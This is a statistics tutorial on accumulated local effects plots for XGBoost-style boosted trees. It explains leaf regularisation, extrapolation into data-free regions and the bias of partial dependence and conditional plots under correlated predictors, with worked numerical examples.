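# Accumulated local effects plots for gradient-boosted trees with correlated predictors and sparse data

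## Boosted trees and the question an effect plot answers

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot shows how a fitted model's prediction changes, on average, as one predictor (input variable) moves through the values found in the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed it for models too complicated to understand from their formulas. The prediction function f is the fitted model, treated as a fixed rule that turns predictor values into a prediction. An ALE plot is one kind of effect plot, which reduces a function of many predictors to a curve in one of them.

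Boosted tree models are among the most common models that need such plots. A boosted tree model is a sum of many small decision trees, and XGBoost is a widely used program for fitting one. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the program, reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle during 2015 used it. These models have too many trees for anyone to read one by one. Apley's example, a model of personal income, has 6,000. The way the trees are fitted also affects the shape of any curve drawn from the model, especially where there are few observations.

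### Adding trees one at a time

A decision tree sorts observations by yes-or-no rules about single predictors, such as whether a flat's floor area is below 60 square metres. Each rule is a split, and the groups at the end of the rules are the leaves. Every leaf holds one number, which is the tree's output for all observations that land there. A boosted tree model adds these outputs. In slightly adapted notation from Aragón Mladosich and Croux (2026), in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression*, the prediction function is

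f(x) = b + η · [t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_K(x)]

Here b is a starting prediction (typically the mean outcome), t₁(x) is the leaf value that the first tree assigns to an observation x, and K is the number of trees. The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, scales down every tree's contribution.

The procedure comes from *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001). Under squared error, each new tree fits the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the current predictions. Earlier trees stay unchanged. XGBoost extends this to other loss functions using two quantities per observation. The gradient g is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and the Hessian h is the second derivative. For XGBoost's default loss, half the squared residual, g is the prediction minus the outcome and h is always 1.

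Write G for the sum of the gradients in a leaf and H for the sum of the Hessians. Chen and Guestrin derive the best value for the leaf as

w = −G / (H + λ)

where λ is a penalty on large leaf values. The same sums determine the splits. For a candidate split into a left and a right group, the reduction in penalised loss is

½ · [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

with γ a fixed charge for each additional leaf. The program compares the candidates on every available predictor, takes the one with the largest gain, and repeats the search inside the two new groups.

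In a small example, four flats measure 30, 40, 80 and 100 square metres and rent for 600, 700, 1,200 and 1,500 euros. The starting prediction is the mean, 1,000 euros, so the residuals are −400, −300, 200 and 500. Each tree has a single split, with λ = 1, γ = 0 and η = 0.3. A split between 40 and 80 square metres has a gain of about 163,000, against 94,000 for a split between 80 and 100 and 60,000 for one between 30 and 40. The first tree therefore splits between 40 and 80, which gives leaf values of −233 and +233, and the learning rate reduces these to −70 and +70. The predictions are now 930 euros for the two small flats and 1,070 for the two large ones. The next three trees split in the same place, because most of the remaining error is still due to the difference between the small flats and the large ones. The fifth tree is the first to separate the flat of 80 square metres from the flat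 of 100.

The search is greedy. It takes the best immediate split without considering what later splits might add. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* notes that this works well most of the time but fails in some edge cases, since each step considers one predictor at a time. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of any single choice but requires more trees. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, Friedman found that the best squared-error model at a learning rate of 1 had 15 trees and an error of 0.48, measured relative to the best constant prediction. At 0.125, the best model had 146 trees and an error of 0.32. Lowering the rate to 0.03 took 855 trees and did not reduce the error further.

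### Small leaves, steps and flat tails

With squared error, H is the number of observations n in the leaf, so the leaf formula reduces to the mean residual multiplied by n / (n + λ). At XGBoost's default of λ = 1, a leaf of 100 observations keeps 99% of its unregularised value and a leaf of 2 keeps two thirds. In the example, the mean residual of each pair of flats was 350 in absolute value, and two thirds of that is 233.

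Later trees can reduce this shrinkage, because each is fitted to the residual that earlier trees leave. If ten trees in a row formed the same leaf at a learning rate of 0.3, about 11% of the original residual would remain in the leaf of 2 observations and about 3% in the leaf of 100. But later trees may not form the same leaf. For residuals of a given size, the gain from isolating a group grows roughly with the number of observations in it, so the algorithm tends to choose splits elsewhere over isolating a small group. Training also usually stops at the number of trees that suits the data as a whole.

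A further setting can rule out small leaves altogether. In XGBoost's parameter documentation, `min_child_weight` is the smallest Hessian sum allowed in a new leaf, with a default of 1. For squared error, this is a minimum number of observations. If an analyst sets it to 10, any split on floor area must leave at least ten flats on its upper side, so no tree can split above the tenth-largest floor area in the data. From that value upwards, f is exactly constant in floor area, whatever the rents of the largest flats.

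Candidate splits are also sparser where there are fewer observations. XGBoost's default method sorts each continuous predictor into at most 256 bins, and Chen and Guestrin describe placing candidate thresholds at percentiles, which spreads them evenly over the observations rather than over the predictor's range. If 1% of the flats have floor areas in the top third of the range, that third contains only two or three candidates.

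A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so a sum of trees is constant between neighbouring thresholds. Friedman calls the results "piecewise constant approximations". If one predictor moves while the others stay fixed, the prediction changes only in jumps. With hundreds of trees and a small learning rate, the jumps may be so small and frequent that the graph looks smooth, but it is still flat below the lowest threshold and above the highest.

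Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, encountered this problem when they forecast hard-drive failures using boosted trees with calendar year as a predictor. For any year after the training period, the model returns the value of the leaf that holds the last training years, so it cannot continue a rising trend. This happens because each leaf predicts a constant. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) replaces the constants with a statistical model inside each leaf, so that predictions can follow a local trend and grow more uncertain away from the data.

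A flat stretch on an effect plot has at least two possible explanations. The outcome may not depend on the predictor there, or there may have been too few observations for the trees to split on. Restricting the plot to observed values does not remove this ambiguity, because the outermost split threshold can lie well inside the observed range. Regions with few observations are not always flat, however. With `min_child_weight` at its default, a regression tree may give a single unusual apartment its own leaf, which produces a step in the curve based only on that apartment's rent.

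### Two predictors that move together

So far we have considered only floor area. Real flats also have a number of rooms, which is correlated with floor area, meaning that larger flats tend to have more rooms. For example, 1,000 flats might be distributed as follows.

| Floor area | 1 room | 2–3 rooms | 4 or more rooms | All flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m² | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| 50–100 m² | 50 | 400 | 50 | 500 |
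| Over 100 m² | 0 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All flats | 290 | 520 | 190 | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of rooms across flats of all sizes. Of these flats, 29% have one room, 52% have two or three, and 19% have four or more. Each row above it gives the conditional distribution of rooms among flats of a given size. Among flats under 50 square metres, 80% have one room, 20% have two or three, and none have four or more. If floor area and number of rooms were independent, every row would match the bottom one.

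Two cells are empty. The data envelope is the region of joint predictor values where training observations lie. A four-room flat of 40 square metres is outside it, even though each value is ordinary on its own. Evaluating f at such a combination is extrapolation, but the model still returns a number. A tree that splits on floor area first may send the flat to a leaf of small, cheap flats, while a tree that splits on rooms first may send it to a leaf of large, expensive ones. The training data contain no such flat that could have corrected either result. Apley notes that, in general, a flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to extrapolate reliably, whereas a simple formula of the correct form might.

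A main effect is a curve that summarises how the prediction depends on one predictor alone, such as rent against floor area. An interaction is present when the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. For example, an extra room might add 150 euros to the predicted rent of a flat of 120 square metres but nothing at 60, where it only makes the other rooms smaller. A tree can produce this interaction by splitting first on floor area and then on rooms within one of the resulting groups. A model made only of single-split trees has no interactions, because each tree uses one predictor and the model is therefore a sum of step functions, one per predictor. XGBoost's default depth of six levels is more than enough to allow interactions.

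Correlation is a property of the data, while interaction is a property of f, and either can occur without the other.

### Classifiers and the log-odds scale

When the outcome is yes or no, e.g., whether a flat finds a tenant within a week, the trees add up to the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability, rather than to the probability itself. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum corresponds to a valid probability. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. XGBoost's documentation page *Intercept* accordingly states that an initial probability of 0.5 adds 0 to the raw output.

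XGBoost's standard objective for two classes, `binary:logistic`, returns probabilities, and the option `output_margin=True` returns the log-odds instead. An analyst has to choose one of them as f before computing any curve. Apley used the log-odds in the income example, which concerns 30,162 people in US census data from 1994. (Friedman's original formulation works with half the log-odds, so a curve in those units needs doubling before a comparison.)

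The choice of scale affects what the plot shows. A rise of 1 in the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it raises a probability of 50% to 73% and one of 1.8% only to 4.7%. A model with no interactions on the log-odds scale will therefore have them on the probability scale, because the same step adds 23 percentage points for one flat and 3 for another. The log-odds scale is closer to the way the trees combine, but probabilities are easier to explain to a client or a patient.

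The scale also affects which leaves are small. When an outcome is rare, a leaf can hold hundreds of observations and still be shrunk heavily. For a classifier with the usual logistic loss, an observation's Hessian is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0196 at 2%. A `min_child_weight` of 1 therefore requires four observations at 50% and 52 at 2%. With λ = 1, a leaf of 100 observations at a predicted probability of 2% keeps only about two thirds of its unregularised value, the same share as a leaf of two in regression. Amer and Long, whose drives fail at a rate of one or two per hundred per year, required at least 500 rows per leaf and set λ to 10. With that λ, a leaf of 500 at a probability of 1.5% would keep only about 42% of its unregularised value.

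### The model, the population and the intervention

People try to answer three different questions with an effect plot. The first, about the model, is how f changes as the number of rooms changes. The second, about the population, is how rents relate to rooms and floor area among the flats from which the data came. The third, about intervention, is what would happen to the rent of a particular flat if its owner split one room into two with a wall.

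An effect plot describes the model f directly, because f can be evaluated at any input. That description can be correct and still be wrong about the population. In the drive-failure forecasts, a flat line after the last training year describes f exactly but is not evidence that failure rates have stopped changing. Shrinkage, early stopping and the division of influence between near-duplicate predictors also make effects in f differ from those in the population. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) likewise cautions that conclusions drawn from its own plots about the process behind the data "need further assumptions".

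Predicting the effect of an intervention requires more still, and even a model that describes the population perfectly may not help. Amer and Long report that drives fail at a rate of 86% a year in the first 30 days after an initial warning from their built-in monitoring, and at 5.7% a year once two years have passed. A model that reproduced those rates would be right about the population, and its curve for time since the warning would fall steeply. But as Amer and Long point out, the drives that fail soon after a warning leave the group and the sturdier ones remain, so the falling curve does not show that waiting makes a drive safer.

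Some knowledge of causes can narrow the gap. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) trained XGBoost models according to a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The resulting model of energy use relied on the two variables that cause energy use and no longer on a spurious correlation with personnel. However, neither the fitted model nor an effect plot can supply the causal graph.

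The function f depends on all the predictors, but a main-effect curve shows only one, so an analyst asking about the model must still choose how to average over the rest. At a floor area of 40 square metres, for example, the analyst can average over the marginal distribution of the number of rooms, which includes four-room flats, or over the conditional distribution given that area, which excludes them. When the predictors are correlated, the two averages can produce very different curves from the same f.

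## How correlated predictors mislead partial dependence and conditional averages

Partial dependence (PD) averages the prediction over the marginal distribution of the other predictors. Friedman introduced it in 2001, in the same paper as gradient boosting, and Apley calls it the most popular way to show what a predictor does in a black-box model. The conditional average plot (M plot) instead averages the prediction over the other predictors' conditional distribution given the plotted predictor. Both plots fail when predictors are correlated. PD requires predictions from outside the data envelope. An M plot avoids this, but its curve mixes the effect of the plotted predictor with the effects of the predictors correlated with it.

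### Two averages of the same model

Let x₁ be the plotted predictor and let X₂ stand for all the others. The PD function is

PD(x₁) = E[f(x₁, X₂)]

where the expectation runs over the marginal distribution of X₂. To estimate it from n observations, the analyst sets the plotted predictor to x₁ in every row of the data, leaves the rest of the row as it is, and averages the n predictions:

(1/n) · Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂), over all observations i

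Repeating this for a range of values of x₁ gives the curve. The M plot uses the conditional expectation instead:

M(x₁) = E[f(X₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁]

Its simplest estimate is the same average over fewer rows, namely the n(x₁) observations whose own value of the plotted predictor lies close to x₁:

(1/n(x₁)) · Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂), over observations i near x₁

For a floor area of 40 square metres, PD therefore uses all 1,000 flats from the earlier table, while the M plot uses only flats of about that size.

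The table also shows how much the results can differ. Suppose floor area contributes 600, 800 or 1,000 euros to the rent in the three size bands, and the number of rooms adds 0, 100 or 200 euros. With no noise or interaction, a main-effect curve for floor area should rise by 400 euros.

Two different trees can fit all seven occupied cells perfectly. The first splits on rooms and then on floor area within each group. No flat with four or more rooms has less than 50 square metres, so splitting that group at 50 would not improve the fit. The tree therefore puts a four-room flat of 40 square metres in the same leaf as four-room flats between 50 and 100 square metres, and predicts 1,000 euros instead of the correct 800. The second tree splits on floor area first. It groups the same flat with two- and three-room flats under 50 square metres and predicts 700 euros. In the other empty cell, a one-room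 flat of over 100 square metres should cost 1,000 euros, but the first tree predicts 800 and the second 1,100.

| Curve for floor area (euros) | Under 50 m² | 50–100 m² | Over 100 m² | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of floor area alone | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 400 |
| PD, tree that splits on rooms first | 728 | 890 | 1,032 | 304 |
| PD, tree that splits on floor area first | 671 | 890 | 1,119 | 448 |
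| M plot, either tree | 620 | 900 | 1,170 | 550 |

Both trees predict every flat in the data correctly, but one PD curve is not steep enough and the other is too steep. The errors come entirely from the two empty cells, which have a weight of 19% in the PD value for small flats and 29% in the value for large ones. The M plot gives these cells no weight, so it is the same for both trees. But it rises 150 euros too much, because large flats have more rooms and the curve for floor area includes the rent for those rooms. A boosted tree model usually contains trees of both kinds. Their errors in the empty cells may partly cancel, but the data do not determine by how much.

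### Why the M plot absorbs other effects

The M plot's error does not depend on a badly fitted model. Take the function f = x₁ + x₂², which Apley uses as a test case, and suppose the fitted model reproduces it exactly. Then

M(x₁) = E[X₁ + X₂² | X₁ = x₁] = x₁ + E[X₂² | X₁ = x₁]

The last term is constant if the predictors are independent and only shifts the curve up or down, but if they are correlated, it changes with x₁ and alters the curve's shape. PD avoids this problem here because PD(x₁) = x₁ + E[X₂²], and E[X₂²] is constant whatever the correlation.

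In Apley's simulations, the two predictors lie along the line x₁ = x₂, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. The first has a linear effect, x₁, and the second a quadratic effect, x₂². Away from the ends of the line, for a given x₁, X₂ has a mean of about x₁ and a variance of about 0.005. The expected value of X₂² is therefore about x₁² + 0.005, and the M plot of x₁ is close to x₁ + x₁². The M plot of x₂ is E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] + x₂², or about x₂ + x₂². The two plots therefore show almost the same curve, although the predictors have different effects. Between 0.2 and 0.8, each predictor's own contribution rises by 0.6, while each M plot rises by about 1.2.

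Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression. Suppose that an outcome depends on two predictors with slopes β₁ and β₂, and an analyst regresses it on the first alone. The estimated slope will then tend towards

β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

The second term is the effect of the omitted predictor multiplied by that predictor's average change when X₁ rises by one unit. An M plot makes the same omission even though the model includes both predictors, because the averaging takes place after the fitting.

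The bias can be large enough to reverse the direction of an effect. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works with the function

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

where x₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. With x₁ at its mean, one more unit of x₂ raises f by 0.5. With x₂ at its mean, one more unit of x₁ raises f by 6. If the correlation is −0.9, an increase of one unit in x₂ goes with an average decrease of 0.36 in x₁. The slope of the M plot for x₂, at the centre of the data, is then 0.5 − 0.36 · 6 = −1.66. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.66. The PD curve has a slope of 0.5 in both cases.

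A predictor that the model never uses can also have a steep M plot if it is correlated with one that the model does use. Grömping points out that Friedman had already criticised this kind of average in 2001, and knows of no scientific recommendation in its favour. For the population, the M plot does show what the model predicts on average for flats of a given size, with whatever else is typical of such flats, but it is a mistake to read this as the effect of size.

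### How tree splits fill the empty corners

If PD is exact for f = x₁ + x₂², its errors in practice must come from the difference between this function and the fitted model. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) derives the general result that systematic bias in the model passes directly into the PD curve, while averaging over held-out data adds no bias. The accuracy of the curve therefore depends on how wrong the model is at the points that PD uses.

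Apley's first example has 200 observations along the line x₁ = x₂, with outcomes exactly equal to x₁ + x₂². The model is a single regression tree with 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation. The true effects are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. At small values, the PD curve for x₁ was much too high and the PD curve for x₂ was much too low. The two M plots were close to each other and far from both true effects, as the derivation implies. The ALE curves, which add up changes in prediction over short intervals, were close to the truth for both predictors.

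Apley traces the PD errors to the two corners without data. The tree's predictions were far too high in the upper left corner, where x₁ is small and x₂ is large, and too low in the lower right corner, where x₁ is large and x₂ is small. One would expect errors in these directions if the tree's most important splits are on x₂. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, for example, the true value is 1.01. But the only observations with x₂ near 0.9 also have x₁ near 0.9, and their outcomes are around 1.71. A tree that has separated observations by x₂ will predict close to 1.71 across that whole band, including the part without data. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the true value is 0.94, but the same tree would predict about 0.24.

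Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied the same mechanism in random forests, which average many trees instead of adding them one after another. Their outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They generated 200 observations with a correlation of 0.9 between the predictors and averaged the results of 100 forests. Inside the data cloud, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁, but in the empty corners they also changed with x₂. The boundaries of ten individual trees show that a leaf covering an empty corner has to extend either horizontally or vertically to reach the data, so each tree fills the corner with a local average from one end of the data cloud or the other. Averaging these trees gives predictions that depend on both predictors, so the PD curve for x₂ shows an effect that does not exist.

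Neither simulation used boosting, but boosted trees have the same rectangular leaves, so the same choice arises in a corner with no data. f can therefore contain interactions that are absent from the data. In the rent example, each tree contains an interaction even though the true contributions are additive.

Partial dependence goes wrong in a different way with other flexible models. Apley's second example uses the same predictors, outcomes with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and a neural network with ten hidden nodes. Apley generated 50 datasets of 200 observations and fitted the network to each. Its cross-validated R² (the share of variance explained) was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allows. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time. The PD curves varied so much between datasets, and were often so far from the true effects, that Apley considers them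 of little use.

Hooker and Mentch describe the contrast as one of bias and variance. In the empty corners, neural networks' predictions fluctuate from one fit to the next, whereas forests' predictions tend to be wrong in the same direction. This makes the problem harder to notice with trees, because refitting a forest may produce the same wrong PD curve, while refitting a network may produce a visibly different one.

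Trees do not always extrapolate so poorly. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which shows one observation's prediction as a single predictor varies. A PD curve is the average of these curves. In one of the paper's simulations, a random forest was fitted to 1,000 observations, with none in the quadrant where both predictors are positive. The ICE curves showed that the forest had continued the polynomial relationship from the observed region into the empty one. Whether that is right depends on the application, since the data contain no information about the empty region.

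### Equal accuracy, unequal extrapolation

An analyst cannot tell from the usual measures of accuracy which case applies. Grömping simulated 2,000 observations from the function with the interaction, adding noise with a variance of 4, at correlations of −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and fitted four models to each dataset: a linear regression with the interaction, a linear regression without it, and two random forests of 1,000 trees. The forests differed only in `mtry`, the number of randomly chosen predictors considered at each split. With `mtry` at 1, each split uses x₁ or x₂ at random, while with `mtry` at 2 the algorithm always uses the better of the two.

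Grömping knew the true function and so could compare it with each model over a whole grid of predictor values, including the corners with no data.

| Model | R² on the data, correlation −0.9 | Grid error, −0.9 | Grid error, 0 | Grid error, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with interaction | 96.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Linear, without interaction | 94.4% | 29.3 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Random forest, `mtry` = 1 | 95.3% | 336.4 | 84.1 | 175.2 |
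| Random forest, `mtry` = 2 | 95.3% | 133.4 | 31.9 | 78.2 |

The errors are mean squared errors. At a correlation of −0.9, both forests have an R² of 95.3%, but one has a grid error two and a half times that of the other. The forests' predictions over the grid are off by about 18 and 12 in the units of the outcome, compared with a noise standard deviation of 2. The linear model without the interaction has the lowest R² of the four models but is much more accurate over the grid than either forest.

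Grömping calculated R² on the training data, but a separate test set would not solve the problem, because test observations normally come from the same population and are missing from the same corners of the predictor space. Cross-validation would therefore select the model that extrapolates better only by accident.

The grid errors overstate the error in a PD curve. The grid gives every combination equal weight and runs to about four standard deviations on either side of the mean of x₂, while PD weights the other predictors by how often their values occur. Even without correlation, the forest with `mtry` at 1 has a grid error of 84, but its PD curve for x₂ matches the correct line well except near the ends.

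At a correlation of −0.9, the correct PD curve for x₂ is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, but the curve from the forest with `mtry` at 1 is almost flat, with a slight rise in the middle and a fall towards each end. Grömping explains this with the ICE curves. Each one tends to rise gently near its own observation and fall farther away, where the combination of x₁ and x₂ no longer occurs in the data. At any given value of x₂, only a minority of the curves are rising, so averaging them almost eliminates the rise that the forest correctly learned near the observations.

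### When partial dependence is safe

PD is safe when the predictors are nearly independent or the model extrapolates well. Hooker and Mentch argue that the curves are misleading only when the model is flexible and the predictors are correlated.

With independent predictors, the marginal and conditional distributions are the same, so PD and M plots coincide, and PD needs few predictions from outside the data envelope. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that, in this case, the mean prediction plus the centred PD curves of all predictors is the best approximation to f, in squared error, that uses one curve per predictor, so multiplying each curve by its own coefficient cannot improve it.

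When predictors are correlated, rescaling the PD curves can make their sum fit the model's own predictions better, and Selbæk and Hammer use the size of the improvement as a sign of dependence. In their simulations of gradient-boosted trees with eight predictors and 2,000 observations, rescaling improved the R² of this fit by 1.4% at a correlation of 0.3, 4.8% at 0.6 and 7.1% at 0.85. With independent predictors, the change was within 0.3% of zero. The fit of the unscaled curves therefore appears to deteriorate gradually as correlation rises, with no obvious threshold below which correlation is harmless. The check requires only one additional least-squares fit, but the gain at a given correlation differs too much between types of model to serve as a common scale.

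A model extrapolates well if its form is right both within and beyond the data. *Model Interpretation* (2018) notes that, for a linear model without interactions, the PD curve of a predictor is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient. Correlation between predictors does not change this. If f is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of single predictors, PD also recovers each function exactly, up to a constant. A boosted model made of single-split trees is additive, so its PD curves describe f exactly however strong the correlation. This is not guaranteed with deeper trees.

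At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled sum of PD curves reproduced tree ensembles more closely than it did smoother models. The R² was 0.885 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.905 for random forests, compared with 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. A possible reason, which Selbæk and Hammer suggest but have not tested, is that a tree ensemble's predictions stay within limits set by its leaf values, while a smooth function can keep rising or falling outside the data.

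However, the individual curves can be wrong even when their sum fits well. In the rent example, the tree that splits on floor area first has a PD curve for floor area that rises by 448 euros instead of 400, and one for rooms that rises by 150 instead of 200. Together they rise by 598 euros, close to the correct 600. Since large flats usually have many rooms, the errors mostly cancel for the flats in the data, and a test on the sum would hardly detect that PD had moved part of the effect of rooms to floor area.

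Strong correlation does not always distort the PD curve. Grömping fitted a random forest to the fuel economy of 392 cars, in which engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, and the PD and ALE curves were fairly similar. The curves disagreed most clearly for horsepower in a linear regression with interactions. That model extrapolated its interactions to combinations such as high horsepower with a small engine, where the forest's ICE curves were flat. A parametric model's PD curve is therefore reliable only to the extent that the model's formula also holds for such combinations.

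Current guidance is more cautious than these results require. The 2026 survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends PD for independent inputs and warns that strong correlation can make it misleading. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists extrapolation as a pitfall of both PD and Shapley values. It advises analysts to report how strongly the predictors depend on each other and to interpret dependent predictors jointly. This caution seems reasonable for a boosted model with deep trees and correlated predictors, because the analyst usually cannot measure the error in regions of the predictor space that contain no data.

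Some gaps in the training data matter more than others. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, for which this kind of calculation requires predictions for pregnant men, which no one needs. Grömping considers combinations that are possible but missing from the training data more important. If a developer plans to build four-room flats of 45 square metres, the model's predictions for such flats are relevant. A PD curve does include them, but only as part of an average, so the reader cannot see them separately. Their relevance also does not make them more reliable.

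Hooker and Mentch warn that repairing PD by averaging only the parts of the ICE curves that lie within the data envelope could be strongly misleading, because the observations being averaged then change along the axis. At 40 square metres they would be mostly one-room flats and at 120 mostly flats with four rooms or more, so the curve would again include the rent for the additional rooms. As Grömping also notes, this repair makes PD more like an M plot. ALE also uses only nearby observations, but it averages the changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves.

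## Computing an accumulated local effects curve step by step

An ALE curve is a running sum of the average changes in prediction across short intervals of the plotted predictor, shifted to have a mean of zero. Each change is the difference between two predictions for the same observation, with only the plotted predictor's value changed, which removes whatever a correlated predictor contributes on its own.

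### From an integral to a sum

For a smooth f, Apley defines the curve with a derivative:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f(X₁, X₂)/∂X₁ | X₁ = z] dz − c, with z running from z₀ to x₁

The derivative is the rate at which an observation's prediction changes with the plotted predictor. The expectation averages this rate over the conditional distribution of the other predictors when the plotted predictor equals z. The integral adds up these average rates from z₀, a point just below the smallest observed value, to x₁. The constant c centres the curve so that its mean over the data is zero. Changing z₀ would only shift the curve up or down before centring.

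This formula does not work directly for boosted trees. Their prediction function is flat between split thresholds and jumps at them, so its derivative is zero except at the thresholds, where it is undefined. The integral would give a flat line for every predictor. Apley therefore replaces the derivative with a difference over a short interval, and the integral with a sum over intervals. Letting the intervals shrink towards zero extends the definition to trees. The estimate from data uses differences rather than derivatives for every kind of model.

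The first step is to divide the range of the plotted predictor into K intervals at the points z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. Each observation falls into one interval, and interval k covers values greater than z_{k−1} and up to and including z_k. Apley places these points at quantiles so that the intervals hold about equal numbers of observations.

Next, the analyst moves every observation to both ends of its own interval, leaves its other predictors alone, and takes the difference between the two predictions. For observation i in interval k, this local effect is

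f(z_k, xᵢ₂) − f(z_{k−1}, xᵢ₂)

Let Δ_k be the average local effect of the n_k observations in interval k. Adding these averages from the left gives the uncentred curve, which starts at g(z₀) = 0:

g(z_k) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_k

The last step subtracts the average height of this curve over the n observations:

ALE(z_k) = g(z_k) − (1/n) · Σₘ nₘ · g(zₘ), over all intervals m

The calculation uses neither the observed outcomes nor the predictions at the observations' own values of x₁. The help page *ale*, from the R package effectplots, describes each local effect as a difference in partial dependence that uses only the observations in the interval. In this sense, an ALE curve is a series of very short PD curves joined end to end, each computed from a different group of observations.

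### Why a correlated predictor drops out

In the function f = x₁ + x₂², the second predictor distorted the M plot of the first. Its local effects are

(z_k + xᵢ₂²) − (z_{k−1} + xᵢ₂²) = z_k − z_{k−1}

Both predictions contain the same xᵢ₂², so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Adding up the interval widths gives x₁ plus a constant, which is the correct effect. Apley compares this to paired differences in statistics. When a trial weighs the same patients before and after a diet, differences in height between patients don't distort the comparison. An M plot, by contrast, compares observations near one value of x₁ with different observations near another, and these also differ in x₂.

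The same cancellation occurs whenever f is additive, meaning f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). Every local effect of x₁ in interval k then equals f₁(z_k) − f₁(z_{k−1}), and the running sum is f₁(z_k) − f₁(z₀). The ALE curve of each predictor therefore recovers that predictor's own function at the interval ends, up to a constant. This additive recovery property holds however strong the correlation, and even with a single observation per interval, because all the local effects in an interval are identical. The curve of x₁ recovers f₁ as long as x₁ has no interactions, whatever the form of the rest of f.

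PD has the same property, as noted in the previous section for boosted models with single-split trees. The two methods therefore differ only when f contains interactions. Deep trees usually contain interactions, including accidental ones in regions without data. PD averages over those regions, while ALE mostly avoids them.

Additive recovery also concerns only the fitted function f. If the effect of floor area in the fitted trees includes part of the rent that is really due to the number of rooms, the ALE curve will contain the same error.

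### Nine observations worked through

Suppose a small boosted model has a starting prediction of 10 and three trees:

f = 10 + 4·[x₁ > 2] + 6·[x₂ > 5] + 3·[x₁ > 4 and x₂ > 5]

A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The first two trees have one split each. The third splits on both predictors, which adds an interaction. In the nine observations in the table below, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.93. The interval ends are 0, 3, 5 and 8, so each interval contains three observations.

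| Observation (x₁, x₂) | Interval of x₁ | f at lower end | f at upper end | Local effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 to 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 0 to 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | 0 to 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| (3.5, 4) | 3 to 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| (4, 6) | 3 to 5 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| (5, 7) | 3 to 5 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| (6, 8) | 5 to 8 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| (7, 7) | 5 to 8 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| (8, 9) | 5 to 8 | 23 | 23 | 0 |

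For example, the observation (4, 6) becomes (3, 6) at the lower end and (5, 6) at the upper end. The prediction at the lower end is 10 + 4 + 6 = 20, and the third tree adds 3 at the upper end. The 6 from the second tree is in both predictions, so it cancels when we subtract them.

The average local effects are 4, 2 and 0. Adding these up from 0 gives an uncentred curve with values 0, 4, 6 and 6 at the four interval endpoints. Its average over the observations is (3·4 + 3·6 + 3·6) / 9 = 5.33. Subtracting this average gives ALE values of −5.33, −1.33, 0.67 and 0.67.

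The total rise is 6. The first tree contributes 4, which is the same for every observation. The other 2 is the third tree's step averaged over the three observations in the interval where x₁ crosses 4, two of which have x₂ above 5. No single observation's prediction rises by 6, because moving x₁ from 0 to 8 raises the prediction by 7 if x₂ is above 5 and by 4 otherwise.

A plot usually joins the four points with straight lines, as Seldon describes in *ALE*, the guide to the Python library Alibi. The reader then sees a steady slope between 0 and 3, although f jumps at 2 and is flat on either side. An ALE plot cannot show where within an interval a step occurs.

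### The same data with partial dependence and an M plot

For PD, the analyst sets x₁ to each of the four interval ends for all nine observations. Five of the nine have x₂ above 5, so the average prediction at x₁ = 0 is 10 + 6·5/9 = 13.33. At the other ends it is 17.33, 19 and 19. The curve rises by 5.67, slightly less than the ALE curve does. The first tree contributes 4 to both rises, so the difference comes from the third tree. There, PD uses the share of all observations with x₂ above 5 (five in nine), while ALE uses the share among observations near the step (two in three).

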